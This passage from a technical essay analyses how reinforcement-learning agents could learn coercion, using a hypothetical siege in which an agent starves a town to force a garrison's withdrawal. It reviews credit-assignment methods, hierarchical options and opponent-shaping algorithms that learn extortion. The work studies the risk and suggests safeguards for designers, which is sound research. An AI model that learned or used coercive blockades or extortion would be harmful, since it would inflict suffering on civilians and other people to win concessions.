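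Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, linked distant events through the agent's memory. Their agent stores what it observes and retrieves old observations to help it estimate the value of its present situation. When it retrieves a memory strongly enough, Temporal Value Transport multiplies the value it now expects by 0.9 and adds the result to the reward at the remembered moment. (If the agent retrieves several moments at once, they share this amount.)

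In one task, the agent could pick up a key, then collected apples for unrelated rewards, and finally reached a door that only the key would open. With the standard apple rewards, only the agent with Temporal Value Transport reliably learned to take the key. An ordinary undiscounted agent learned to take it when the apple rewards varied little, but did worse as they varied more. Battles elsewhere would obscure the effect of a blockade in the same way.

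*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that works backwards from the outcome. It divides the probability that the agent took an action, given what happened later, by the probability without that knowledge. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference. Suppose an agent blockades a garrison in half its episodes, and the garrison leaves in 90 per cent of those and 85 per cent of the others. Among the episodes that end in withdrawal, 51.4 per cent contain a blockade, so the ratio is only 1.03. A patrol that happened to be moving at the time would have a ratio of 1 and get no credit.

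Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this only on toy problems. In one, the first choice alone determined the final reward, and the steps in between looked the same and produced random rewards. Bootstrapping failed there, and Monte Carlo learning got worse as the noise increased. The version of their method that conditions on the situation reached was the most robust.

### Step-level credit for language-model agents

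Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, compares the final scores of several runs at the same task and gives every step in a run the same credit. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to credit each step separately instead.

An ordinary value estimate doesn't solve the problem. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) sampled alternative actions for agents at the same point partway through household and shopping tasks, then ran the task to the end several times after each action. Far from the end of the task, the value network trained with PPO ranked these actions little better than chance.

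Their method, SCALE, also predicts the probability that the task will eventually succeed. It credits each action with the change in that probability plus a fading share of later changes, and gives this credit less weight when the predictions are poor. With a seven-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded on 83.8 per cent of the shopping tasks, against 68.7 per cent for PPO and 79.7 per cent for the best competitor. Crediting only the immediate change, as RUDDER does, lowered another model's score on a tool-use benchmark from 51.75 to 39.75 per cent. But SCALE's episodes were short compared with the siege, averaging between 7 and 19 steps on three text-based benchmarks.

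In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tell the model how a successful run ended, then measure the probability it gives each action, relative to the average action in that run. Their method succeeded on 91.4 per cent of household tasks, compared with 77.6 per cent for GRPO. In successful runs, it discards any negative hindsight credit. So if an agent won a surrender but also committed pointless harm along the way, the harm would still receive the run's overall positive score.

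In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each episode and name the earlier events that explain the reward. Their method moves the reward to those events and can then repeat the process for whatever made them possible. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game, with all rewards held back until the end of the episode. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, PPO learned almost nothing, and the new method earned about twice as much as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model.

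*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's rule to segments of a model's written reasoning. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the credit for a step when later actions and chance explain most of the variation in results. In the siege, this would move the credit for a single convoy back towards the score of the whole episode.

### Blockades that only look effective

A good forecast can keep RUDDER from crediting a blockade for garrisons that would have left anyway. Suppose a garrison's departure earns 100 points, and 85 per cent leave without a blockade and 90 per cent with one. The forecast starts at about 85 and rises to 90 when the tenth convoy turns back. RUDDER then credits the blockade with 5 points, and if blockading carries a penalty of 10, the agent learns to leave the roads open. Like any other learner, the network needs many episodes with and without a blockade, but it can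 learn from fewer by recognising rewards that came from other battles.

Credit is harder to assign when a hidden cause affects both the agent's success and the outcome. Suppose a garrison with secret orders to retreat stops escorting its food convoys, which makes them easier to turn back. Complete blockades will then precede many withdrawals that they did not cause. If the agent observes neither the orders nor the missing escorts, the forecast of withdrawal rises sharply when the tenth convoy turns back, and RUDDER assigns reward to that step. Zhang therefore treats credit from value networks and language-model judges as predictive, not causal, until someone checks it against what happens when the agent acts differently.

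A language model that explains one episode at a time also doesn't compare the siege with episodes in which the town was fed. Because its training text describes starving garrisons surrendering, it could credit the convoys after a single success, even where hunger had no effect. Corcoll and colleagues found signs of this dependence on prior knowledge. When their explainer was given mostly anonymous identifiers for recommended videos, their method did worse than training on ordinary step-by-step rewards.

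### Which barriers remain

All these methods address the credit assignment barrier, but their effect on discounting depends on what happens after the reward moves. RUDDER's guarantee assumes γ = 1. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) spreads a conversation's reward over its turns and preserves the total only at γ = 1. Corcoll and colleagues allow the learner to discount after the move, when the reward is already close to its cause.

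At γ = 0.99, the blockade brings an expected gain of 6.7 against a loss of 9.6, so a learner that maximizes discounted reward leaves the town alone. If RUDDER first moves the expected 50 to the convoys, and the learner then discounts as usual, the gain is about 46. The blockade is still a net loss under the original discounted objective, but the agent learns to starve the town because it trains on the redistributed rewards.

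| Method | Weight on a concession 200 steps away, at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 0.13 |
| Hindsight credit assignment | 0.13, times the hindsight ratio |
| Temporal Value Transport | Up to 0.9 |
| RUDDER, discounting after the move | About 0.9 |
| SCALE's success credit | No discount for delay, but scaled by reliability |

A designer who relies on a low discount factor to keep an agent from learning to coerce has to check how the training method assigns credit. Multiplying each moved reward by the discount for its original time step would restore the intended objective.

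These methods redistribute only rewards that the agent has received, so none of them can credit an action for a reward that would have come after the episode ended. If the simulation resets at step 150, before the withdrawal, the agent never receives the reward for it, and the methods cannot trace that reward back to the convoys.

These methods do not produce the first blockade either. Hung and colleagues' agent had to pick up the key by chance before it could learn that the key mattered. RUDDER makes better use of rare successes, since it stores episodes with surprising rewards and trains most often on those it predicts worst. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also suggest filling this store with human demonstrations. Recordings of people playing a war game could supply sieges that the agent would never have completed by itself, and RUDDER would identify turning back convoys as the move to reward.

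Designers could also use the redistributed rewards as a warning, because they show which acts training is about to reinforce. A positive reward for stopping food would be visible before the agent had learned to blockade reliably, whereas an ordinary learner's record would show only a reward at step 200.

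## Longer horizons and hierarchical agents

Designers can handle a delayed reward without moving it back to its cause, either by making the agent more patient or by having it make fewer decisions that each last longer.

### A long war game without hierarchy

OpenAI Five showed that a patient agent could learn to play a long game without hierarchical methods. OpenAI trained it from 2018 to 2019 to play the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times a game. OpenAI trained it with PPO, the method behind several of the pricing agents, and had it play 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally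 believed that such long horizons would require something fundamentally new, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning.

While training the version of its Dota 2 system that was beating amateur teams in mid-2018, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened a reward's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its weight, from 346 decisions (46 seconds of play) to 2,310 (about five minutes). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the effective horizon of the system that beat the champions rose from 60 to 840 seconds. An effective horizon is about 1.4 times the half-life, so 840 seconds corresponds to a half-life of nearly ten minutes and a discount factor of about 0.99984.

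Those 840 seconds contain 6,300 decisions. An agent with the same discount factor that acted once an hour would look ahead almost nine months. With the siege's ratio of cost to prize, it would find bombing campaigns as slow as Kosovo or Linebacker I worth attempting, but not one as slow as Rolling Thunder.

Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon by taking a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains diminished. They started from a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan far ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that an untrained agent could learn at such horizons. Starting with a short horizon and lengthening it later may also have avoided the problem the pricing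 algorithms had near δ = 1, where estimates changed too slowly to be useful.

The longest horizon was not essential either. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, whose horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. (Rerun trained on the finished version of the game throughout, which also helped it.)

OpenAI's learning method had no special mechanism for long delays. It worked like an eligibility trace with λ = 0.95, so each prediction error directly affected only about the last 20 decisions, or less than three seconds of play. Bootstrapping had to carry value back over the remaining minutes. That would be hopeless with a Q-learning table, but OpenAI used a neural network, which can generalise between similar positions, and trained it on batches of one to three million time steps.

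### How much the intermediate rewards helped

OpenAI Five seldom had to wait minutes for a reward. Winning earned each hero 5, but destroying an outer tower earned 2.25, and there were smaller rewards for gold, experience and health. A hero lost 1 for dying. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent with each ten minutes of play. Berner and colleagues chose these rewards from their knowledge of the game, and said they did so to simplify credit assignment. If the designer of a siege task similarly rewarded the agent for each convoy it turned back, the agent would hardly need to learn anything from the withdrawal.

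OpenAI also tried rewarding only the final result in the one-against-one version of the game. Training took about ten times longer and progress stalled for a while, but the agent still reached the level of semi-professional players. Berner and colleagues repeated the test on the full game at small scale, with a horizon of one hour (γ = 0.99996). The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. On this scale, a player rated 8.3 points above an opponent wins about 80 per cent of games. The agent played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end, as one would expect if credit was spreading back from the final result. An agent can therefore learn from an outcome thousands of decisions away, but much more slowly.

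These experiments test patience rather than coercion. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's to stop the agents from finding outcomes that benefited both sides. This made the game zero-sum, so threats have no use in it. If the target does better by giving in than by suffering the threatened harm, the attacker does worse, so it should carry out the harm instead. By contrast, a besieger and a garrison may both prefer an early withdrawal to a long siege.

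### Patient agents that threaten and back down

*Friends, Foes, and First Authors* (Bengal and Lazebnik, 2026), a simulation of academic authorship disputes, comes closer to coercion. It models 10,000 researchers over 1,565 weeks, or about 30 years. They write papers in groups of two to eight, and each paper takes 8 to 88 weeks. Before a paper is finished, any author can demand a higher place in the author list and threaten to block submission. If all the co-authors agree, the author moves up. If anyone refuses, the author can withdraw the demand, which slightly weakens their friendships, or insist. Insisting destroys the paper, ends the author's ties to the co-authors and damages the author's reputation with other researchers.

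Bengal and Lazebnik ran eleven populations of agents, ranging from entirely greedy to entirely strategic. Greedy agents follow a fixed rule based only on the current paper. Strategic agents use a deep Q-network, trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per week, to decide when to make a demand, accept one or back down.

| Average per paper | All greedy | Half strategic | All strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
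| Ultimatums | 0.937 | 0.985 | 1.019 |
| Accepted | 0.427 | 0.331 | 0.325 |
| Withdrawn after a refusal | 0.391 | 0.596 | 0.694 |
| Carried out, destroying the paper | 0.120 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| Papers completed | 85% | 91% | 97% |

In mixed populations, strategic and greedy agents both issued about 0.3 ultimatums for each paper they worked on. But the strategic agents backed down after every refusal, in more than a million ultimatums, whereas the greedy agents destroyed the paper about one time in eight. Strategic agents also earned more, by 31 per cent when they made up a tenth of the population and by 21 per cent when they made up four fifths.

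The study doesn't show whether their longer horizon caused this restraint, because it compares them with greedy agents that don't learn at all, rather than with short-sighted learners. The training reward also included an immediate penalty for destroying a paper, proportional to the work the agent had put into it, and no penalty for backing down. With that reward, even an agent with γ = 0 could have learned to back down. Training the same network at several discount factors would show how much the longer horizon contributes.

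Empty threats also kept working. When every agent was strategic, no agent ever carried out an ultimatum, yet 32 per cent of ultimatums succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when every agent was greedy. Training probably explains this. About a fifth of the training population stayed greedy to the end, so some threats in training were real. An agent's inputs covered its own history of ultimatums but not that of the co-author making the demand, so it could not tell whether the co-author was bluffing.

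Someone can issue an ultimatum without hurting anybody, and the people it threatens decide whether to give in. The besieger in the siege model can't announce a siege in advance, so it has to starve the town to have any effect. If it could make threats, and if starving a town reduced its later rewards, it might learn to bluff as these agents did. Without that later loss or an immediate penalty for starving the town, it would have no reason to threaten starvation without carrying it out.

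### Options, managers and workers

All the agents so far have been "flat", meaning that they choose afresh at every step. A hierarchical agent makes some choices that last for many steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such a choice an option and define it by three parts:

- the situations in which the agent may start it
- the policy the agent follows once it has started
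- the probability of stopping in each situation it reaches.

Their example is opening a door. The agent can start the option only where there is a door, the policy covers reaching for the knob and turning it, and the option stops when the door is open. The agent then picks another option. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can choose between single actions and longer options.

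A "besiege" option might be available whenever the agent's forces hold the roads. Its policy would turn back every convoy, and the option would end after ten. Counting the convoys requires a record of what has happened since the option started, which Sutton and colleagues allow for. They also show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when another choice has become more valuable.

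Another design splits the agent into a manager and a worker. The manager sets a goal, and the worker receives a separate reward for moving towards it, whether or not the goal is useful. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the goal is a direction of change in the network's representation of the situation. The worker acts for several steps and receives more reward the closer the actual change is to that direction. The manager learns from the environment's reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, gives a training rule that shifts the manager's goals towards the direction of the actual change when results are better than the manager predicted.

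In the siege, the manager might set the worker the goal of depleting the town's storehouse. The worker would then earn a reward each time it turned back a convoy, and it could learn to starve the town without ever seeing the garrison withdraw. The manager would only have to learn that garrisons tend to leave once storehouses are empty.

This division also affects penalties. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's original feudal design, published in 1993, hid the environment's reward from the lower levels. If designers built a besieger that way and penalised it for harming civilians, the worker would never receive the penalty. It would starve the town as readily as deliver food if the manager set that goal, and only the manager would weigh the harm against the concession.

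### The siege as a single decision

Suppose the agent chooses among five options at the start of an episode, and one of them is "besiege". An agent choosing at random then completes a blockade one time in five, instead of once in 9.8 million episodes. Since half of all blockades succeed, it sees its first withdrawal after about 10 episodes on average, compared with 20 million for the flat agent. An option that turns back only five convoys would help almost as much, because the agent would only have to choose it twice in a row, which happens one time in 25.

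The option also keeps the agent going through the first few convoys, when it might otherwise give up. At γ = 0.99, it is optimal for a flat agent to finish the siege only after it has turned back three convoys. An agent that commits to the whole option doesn't decide after each convoy whether to continue, but one that can interrupt the option may still abandon the siege after the first.

Hierarchy also reduces the number of decisions through which credit must pass. If the manager makes one decision every 50 steps, the withdrawal at step 200 comes four decisions after the one that began the siege. For the one-step learner in the worked example, the first update to the value of beginning the siege would be 0.001 instead of 10^-199. The estimate would reach half its final value after about 47 identical successful sieges, compared with about 2,000 for the flat agent.

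Whether the concession is now worth waiting for depends on how the agent discounts. Longer decisions do not always change the effective horizon, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as doing so. Sutton and colleagues discount an option's rewards at every ordinary step, so a concession 200 steps away has a weight of 0.99^200, or 0.134, however few decisions the agent makes in between. In *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) point out that the underlying discount factor still determines the horizon with ordinary options, and they propose a modification that lengthens the horizon along with the options.

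Some methods already discount less often. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tests manager–worker systems in which the higher level adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, c, and applies γ once per decision. This is equivalent to discounting each step by γ^(1/c). If each decision covers 50 steps, the concession has a weight of 0.99^4, or about 0.96.

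| How the agent discounts | Weight on the concession | Expected gain | Cost of the blockade | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 every step, with or without options | 0.134 | 6.7 | 9.6 | −2.9 |
| γ = 0.99 once per 2-step decision | 0.366 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| γ = 0.99 once per 10-step decision | 0.818 | 40.9 | 10.0 | 30.9 |
| γ = 0.99 once per 50-step decision | 0.961 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 38.0 |
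| Manager with its own γ of 0.999, every step | 0.819 | 40.9 | 10.0 | 31.0 |

Hierarchy always shortens the chain of decisions between the siege and the withdrawal, but it doesn't remove the discounting barrier if the agent still applies the same γ at every step. If the agent instead discounts once per decision, decisions that each last two steps are enough to make the siege worthwhile at γ = 0.99.

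The last row of the table reflects another common choice, giving the manager and the worker different discount factors. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* notes that this lets the worker concentrate on immediate rewards while the manager takes a longer view. A feudal baseline in *HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, used 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. A designer who checked only the worker's discount factor would underestimate the whole system's time horizon.

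Discounting can still keep the lower-level policies from carrying out the siege. In the version of options that Nachum and colleagues tested, these policies also learned from the environment's reward, discounted at every step. With γ = 0.99, such a policy would lose 1 for each convoy it turned back and give the withdrawal little weight, so it would learn to let the convoys through. The manager might then value a siege that none of its options would carry out. Discounting the environment's reward would not have this effect on a worker rewarded for reaching goals or on a hand-written option.

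### Why hierarchy helps

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, lists several benefits that researchers hope to get from hierarchy: better long-term credit assignment, exploration with whole courses of action instead of single moves, and skills that carry over to new tasks. A siege option could bring all of these. For example, an agent that had learned to starve one town could reuse that skill in the next war.

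Nachum and colleagues tried to find out which benefits of hierarchy are real. They used a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way or push a small block to a target. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while non-hierarchical agents made hardly any progress.

The researchers then trained a flat agent on batches drawn 30 per cent from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70 per cent from the flat agent's own. Once it also learned from rewards added up over three steps, the flat agent performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on every task except the corridor, where it did slightly worse. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the flat agent should still have struggled.

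Nachum and colleagues also built two flat systems that copied only the hierarchical agents' exploration. One alternated between an agent trained on the task and another that practised walking to random places. The other trained five agents on the task and switched between them at random, keeping each in control for several steps at a time. Each system matched the hierarchical agents on all but one of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

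The siege is similar, since an eligibility trace can already pass credit back to the first convoy but can't produce the first blockade. The result also means that a flat agent trained on recordings of a hierarchical one could learn to starve towns too, if its discount factor made the siege worthwhile.

Nachum and colleagues caution that their findings cover only a few designs and tasks, and that they did not test whether skills carry over. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports results that partly contradict theirs. The researchers trained a model to predict sequences, froze it, and then trained a controller that acted on its internal activity. This controller had the highest success rate at the start of training, which points to better exploration. But some competing methods also started with a high success rate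 and never improved on it. The researchers concluded that decisions of the right length help an agent learn from its successes as well as find them. If so, a hierarchical agent acting as a besieger would learn more from a few lucky withdrawals than a flat agent would.

### Who supplies the option

The one-in-five figure holds only if "besiege" is already on the agent's list of options. Someone or something has to put it there first, which is a serious objection to the idea that hierarchy makes coercion easy to learn. Nachum and colleagues likewise point out that the mathematical results in favour of options assume that the agent already has nearly optimal ones, which in practice it usually doesn't. They also cite a 2008 study by Nicholas Jong and colleagues, in which options improved exploration only when the researchers designed them specially, using a great deal of prior knowledge of the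 task. If the besieger has to discover the option through the withdrawal alone, it is no better off than the flat agent.

Designers may well supply high-level actions themselves, for convenience. Even OpenAI Five relied on hand-written rules to buy items and to control the courier that delivered them. A war game built for human players might already offer "blockade this town" as a single order, and an agent connected to the game would be able to use it too.

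The designers' choice of goals can have the same effect. Nachum and colleagues let their managers specify only where the robot should go. A similar manager in a war game could send troops to block a road, but it couldn't set hunger as a goal. If the goals included the amount of food in the town, the manager could set a target of zero, and the worker would learn how to reach it.

In this siege, though, the agent doesn't need an option specific to convoys. Turning back a convoy is the same action each time, so an agent that picks an action at random and repeats it for ten steps will also complete the blockade one time in five. Repeating actions is a general way to explore, and a designer could add it without thinking of sieges. Repetition would help much less if each convoy required a different response.

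Pretraining is another possible source of longer courses of action. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, these came from the pretrained model, so the researchers did not have to write them. A language model trained on accounts of war can already draw on descriptions of how to besiege a town and what besiegers hope to gain. If it commands an army through written orders, it can order a siege in one sentence and leave the individual convoys to its subordinates.

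## Extortion learned across many episodes

In the siege model, a concession comes in the same episode as the harm or not at all. If the garrison's commander learns from one war to the next, however, starving a town can also win concessions in later wars. Suppose he holds out through the first 20 sieges, and from then on withdraws as soon as the besieger turns back a single convoy. The longest starvation and the withdrawals then happen in different wars. An agent whose return covers one war loses 10 by blockading a commander who hasn't learned yet. An agent whose return covers 100 wars loses 10 in each of the first 20 and gains 99 in each of the other 80. The gains outweigh the losses even if the agent values each war at only 0.89 times the one before.

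Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means acting to steer how another agent learns. They have studied it mostly in small games without civilians, where the harm falls directly on the player who decides whether to give in.

### A strategy that makes giving in the best reply

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But when the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other just did.

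Most people who studied this game assumed that neither player could force an unfair split on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. They found strategies, called zero-determinant strategies after a step in the proof, that tie the two players' average scores together in a straight line, whatever the other player does. The extortionate ones enforce

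extorter's score − 1 = χ · (victim's score − 1)

where 1 is what each gets from permanent mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extorter gains three points above that level for every point the victim gains.

To do this, the extorter needs to remember only the last round. The table gives one of Press and Dyson's strategies for χ = 3.

| Last round | Extorter got | Victim got | (Extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (victim's payoff − 1) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
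|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) gives a short argument for why such a strategy works. Over a long game, the extorter's rate of cooperation is the same whether one starts counting at the first round or the second. So its chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated, must average zero. In the table, this difference is −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0, which is the fourth column divided by 26. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, which is the straight-line relation with χ = 3.

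If the victim always cooperates, the extorter still defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the victim averages 1.91. If the victim always defects, both average 1. The victim's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, even though most of the gain goes to the extorter. A greedier extorter can push its own score towards 4.33, but the victim's score then falls towards 1, which leaves the victim less reason to cooperate.

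The victim can learn to cooperate without understanding any of this. Press and Dyson simulated a victim that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy in whatever direction raised its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, it ended up cooperating fully in every run they tried, though they had no proof that it always would. An extorter facing such a learner can fix its strategy and stop paying attention. A victim who realises that the extorter could change its strategy might refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, but this works only if the extorter is paying attention.

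People sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. In an experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe, extortionate programs beat their human partners in every game, but the humans were slow to give in, and programs that played generously earned more on average. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps they saw no point in holding out against a program that would not relent.

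### How much patience extortion needs

Press and Dyson assumed that neither player discounts. Hilbe and colleagues extended the theory to include a discount factor δ, which can also represent the probability of another round. They proved that the range of score relations a player can enforce can only shrink as δ falls.

With the payoffs above, their conditions put the minimum δ at 0.69 for an extortion factor of 3, 0.78 for a factor of 2 and 0.96 for a factor of 1.1. Mild extortion requires a higher δ than harsh extortion because a smaller factor keeps the scores closer together, so later rounds must offset any imbalance more exactly. An equal split is enforceable only without discounting.

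These thresholds are low compared with 0.992 for the siege. At δ = 0.69, the effective horizon is about three rounds. Discounting is a weak barrier here because the extorter can punish a defection in the next round.

The victim also has to look ahead. Suppose both players have been defecting and the extorter uses the strategy in the table. If the victim starts to cooperate, it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round, and the extorter begins to cooperate only gradually. Always cooperating is therefore better than always defecting only if the victim's own δ is above about 0.72. A more short-sighted victim would keep defecting, and the extorter would gain nothing.

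But these thresholds apply to an extorter that already has the strategy and a victim that already responds to it. While the victim still defects in every round, extorting it earns no more than defecting would. The extorter benefits only after the victim has learned to cooperate, which may take many games, so an agent learning extortion from reward needs a horizon long enough to include the victim's learning. The agent also has to adapt more slowly than the victim. Hilbe and colleagues similarly argue that when two separate populations evolve by playing each other, extortion can emerge in whichever adapts more slowly, because slowness acts as a commitment.

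### Threats written by hand

Programmers could exploit learning opponents long before any program learned to do so. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), Littman and Stone played two simple hand-written strategies against Q-learners, the kind of algorithm used in the first pricing experiments. "Godfather" offers a deal that suits both players and, whenever the opponent refuses, holds it to its minimum payoff in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. "Bully" always makes the same move, the one that gives it the highest payoff once the opponent has adapted.

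The Q-learners had a discount factor of 0.9 and played 30,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather averaged 2.95, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation, against a Q-learner that remembered its own last action, but only 1.38 against one with no memory. Without that memory, a learner can't connect the punishment with its cause. A garrison trained without any record of its own refusals might fail to learn from a siege for the same reason.

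Bully did better in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Littman and Stone used mild payoffs: 3 each if both swerve, 3.5 for going straight while the other swerves, 1.5 for swerving alone and 1 each for a crash. Bully always went straight, an unconditional threat that earned it an average of 3.37 against either learner. Godfather, which backed a fair offer with a conditional threat, averaged 2.95 or less.

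### Bringing the victim's learning inside the horizon

The Q-learners were naive learners, meaning they treated other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact when the other agents' policies are fixed and wrong when those agents are also learning. Opponent-shaping methods exploit this error.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. A LOLA agent works out the opponent's next learning step, which depends on the LOLA agent's own policy, then adjusts its policy to raise its return after that step. It needs to know the opponent's policy and learning rule. The original version looks only one learning step ahead.

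*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended this horizon. Its method, M-FOS, treats a series of 100 episodes, called a meta-episode, as a single game. At each step of this larger game, the agent sees both players' latest policies, chooses its policy for the next episode, and receives that episode's return as its reward. The opponent updates its own policy between episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the meta-episode can then find policies that make the opponent more profitable later, without a model of how the opponent learns.

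Lu and colleagues used different payoffs. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table shows how several learners did against a naive learner.

| Learner | Its average score | Naive learner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 |
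| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

LOLA did somewhat better than its opponent, and both did better than two naive learners. M-FOS did much better than it would have under mutual cooperation, and its victim did worse than it would have by defecting in every round. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA gained less because it looks only one step ahead.

The M-MAML row suggests that a long horizon is not enough to learn extortion. This method also takes 100 episodes into account, but it optimises only its starting policy and then learns naively. It scored almost the same as its victim. M-FOS can change its policy after every episode in response to what the victim has learned so far. It played tit-for-tat until the victim had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The victim changed its policy only one learning step at a time, so it kept cooperating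 for a while after cooperation had stopped benefiting it.

That is harsher than Press and Dyson's extortion, which cannot push a victim below the score for mutual defection. M-FOS came closest to their strategy against a different opponent, which could see M-FOS's next policy and work out a nearly optimal reply before playing. M-FOS averaged −0.71 in these games, and the two players' scores fell nearly on a straight line that favoured M-FOS. To Lu and colleagues' knowledge, no learning algorithm had discovered zero-determinant extortion before.

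The method gets past the discounting barrier by discounting future episodes once per episode instead of once per round. Within an episode, the discount factor is 0.96 per round, for an effective horizon of 25 rounds. Between episodes, it is 0.99 per episode, for an effective horizon of 100 episodes. A reward ten episodes away therefore keeps 90 per cent of its weight. With a discount factor of 0.96 at every round of 25-round episodes, it would have kept about 0.004 per cent. A hierarchical agent that discounts once per decision benefits in the same way.

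In these small games, M-FOS had access to its victim's exact policy, which a besieger would not have. Lu and colleagues removed this advantage in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a three-by-three grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. M-FOS had access only to how earlier episodes had gone. Over meta-episodes of 16 episodes, it scored 44.26 against an opponent learning with PPO, and the opponent scored −24.62. When two PPO learners played each other, each scored 4.25. The opponent had learned to leave more of the M-FOS agent's coins alone.

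### When both sides coerce

A threat that works against a learner that gives in can lead to heavy losses against another coercer. Lu and colleagues also ran a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 if they crash. A LOLA agent averaged 0.94 against a naive learner by going straight until the learner swerved. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, which means they crashed about 86 per cent of the time.

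After a single update from most random starting points, LOLA went straight with high probability to make the other driver yield. Each of the two LOLA agents wrongly treated the other as a naive learner that would give way. With these payoffs, going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 1 per cent of the time.

Moving first can decide which coercer wins. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy against LOLA, it averaged −0.94 and LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS also learn its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. Two M-FOS agents hardly ever crashed, averaging −0.01. They had first trained against naive opponents, which were gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents, so they had experience of opponents that don't simply yield.

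Hilbe and colleagues point out that if two extorters in the prisoner's dilemma each insist on twice the other's gain, both gains must be zero, so both players get only the score for mutual defection. In a war, each side might blockade the other's towns while waiting for it to give in, and civilians on both sides would suffer from the deadlock.

Two coercers that keep learning against each other can also end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, then let two of them learn against each other. Their extortionate policies turned into cooperative ones. An extorter still gives its opponent a small reward for cooperating, so each agent could raise its own score by cooperating more.

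The agents learned to cooperate with each other only when they also met naive learners. Groups without naive learners got stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in such a group never watch an opponent learn, so they get no evidence that rewarding cooperation would bring more of it.

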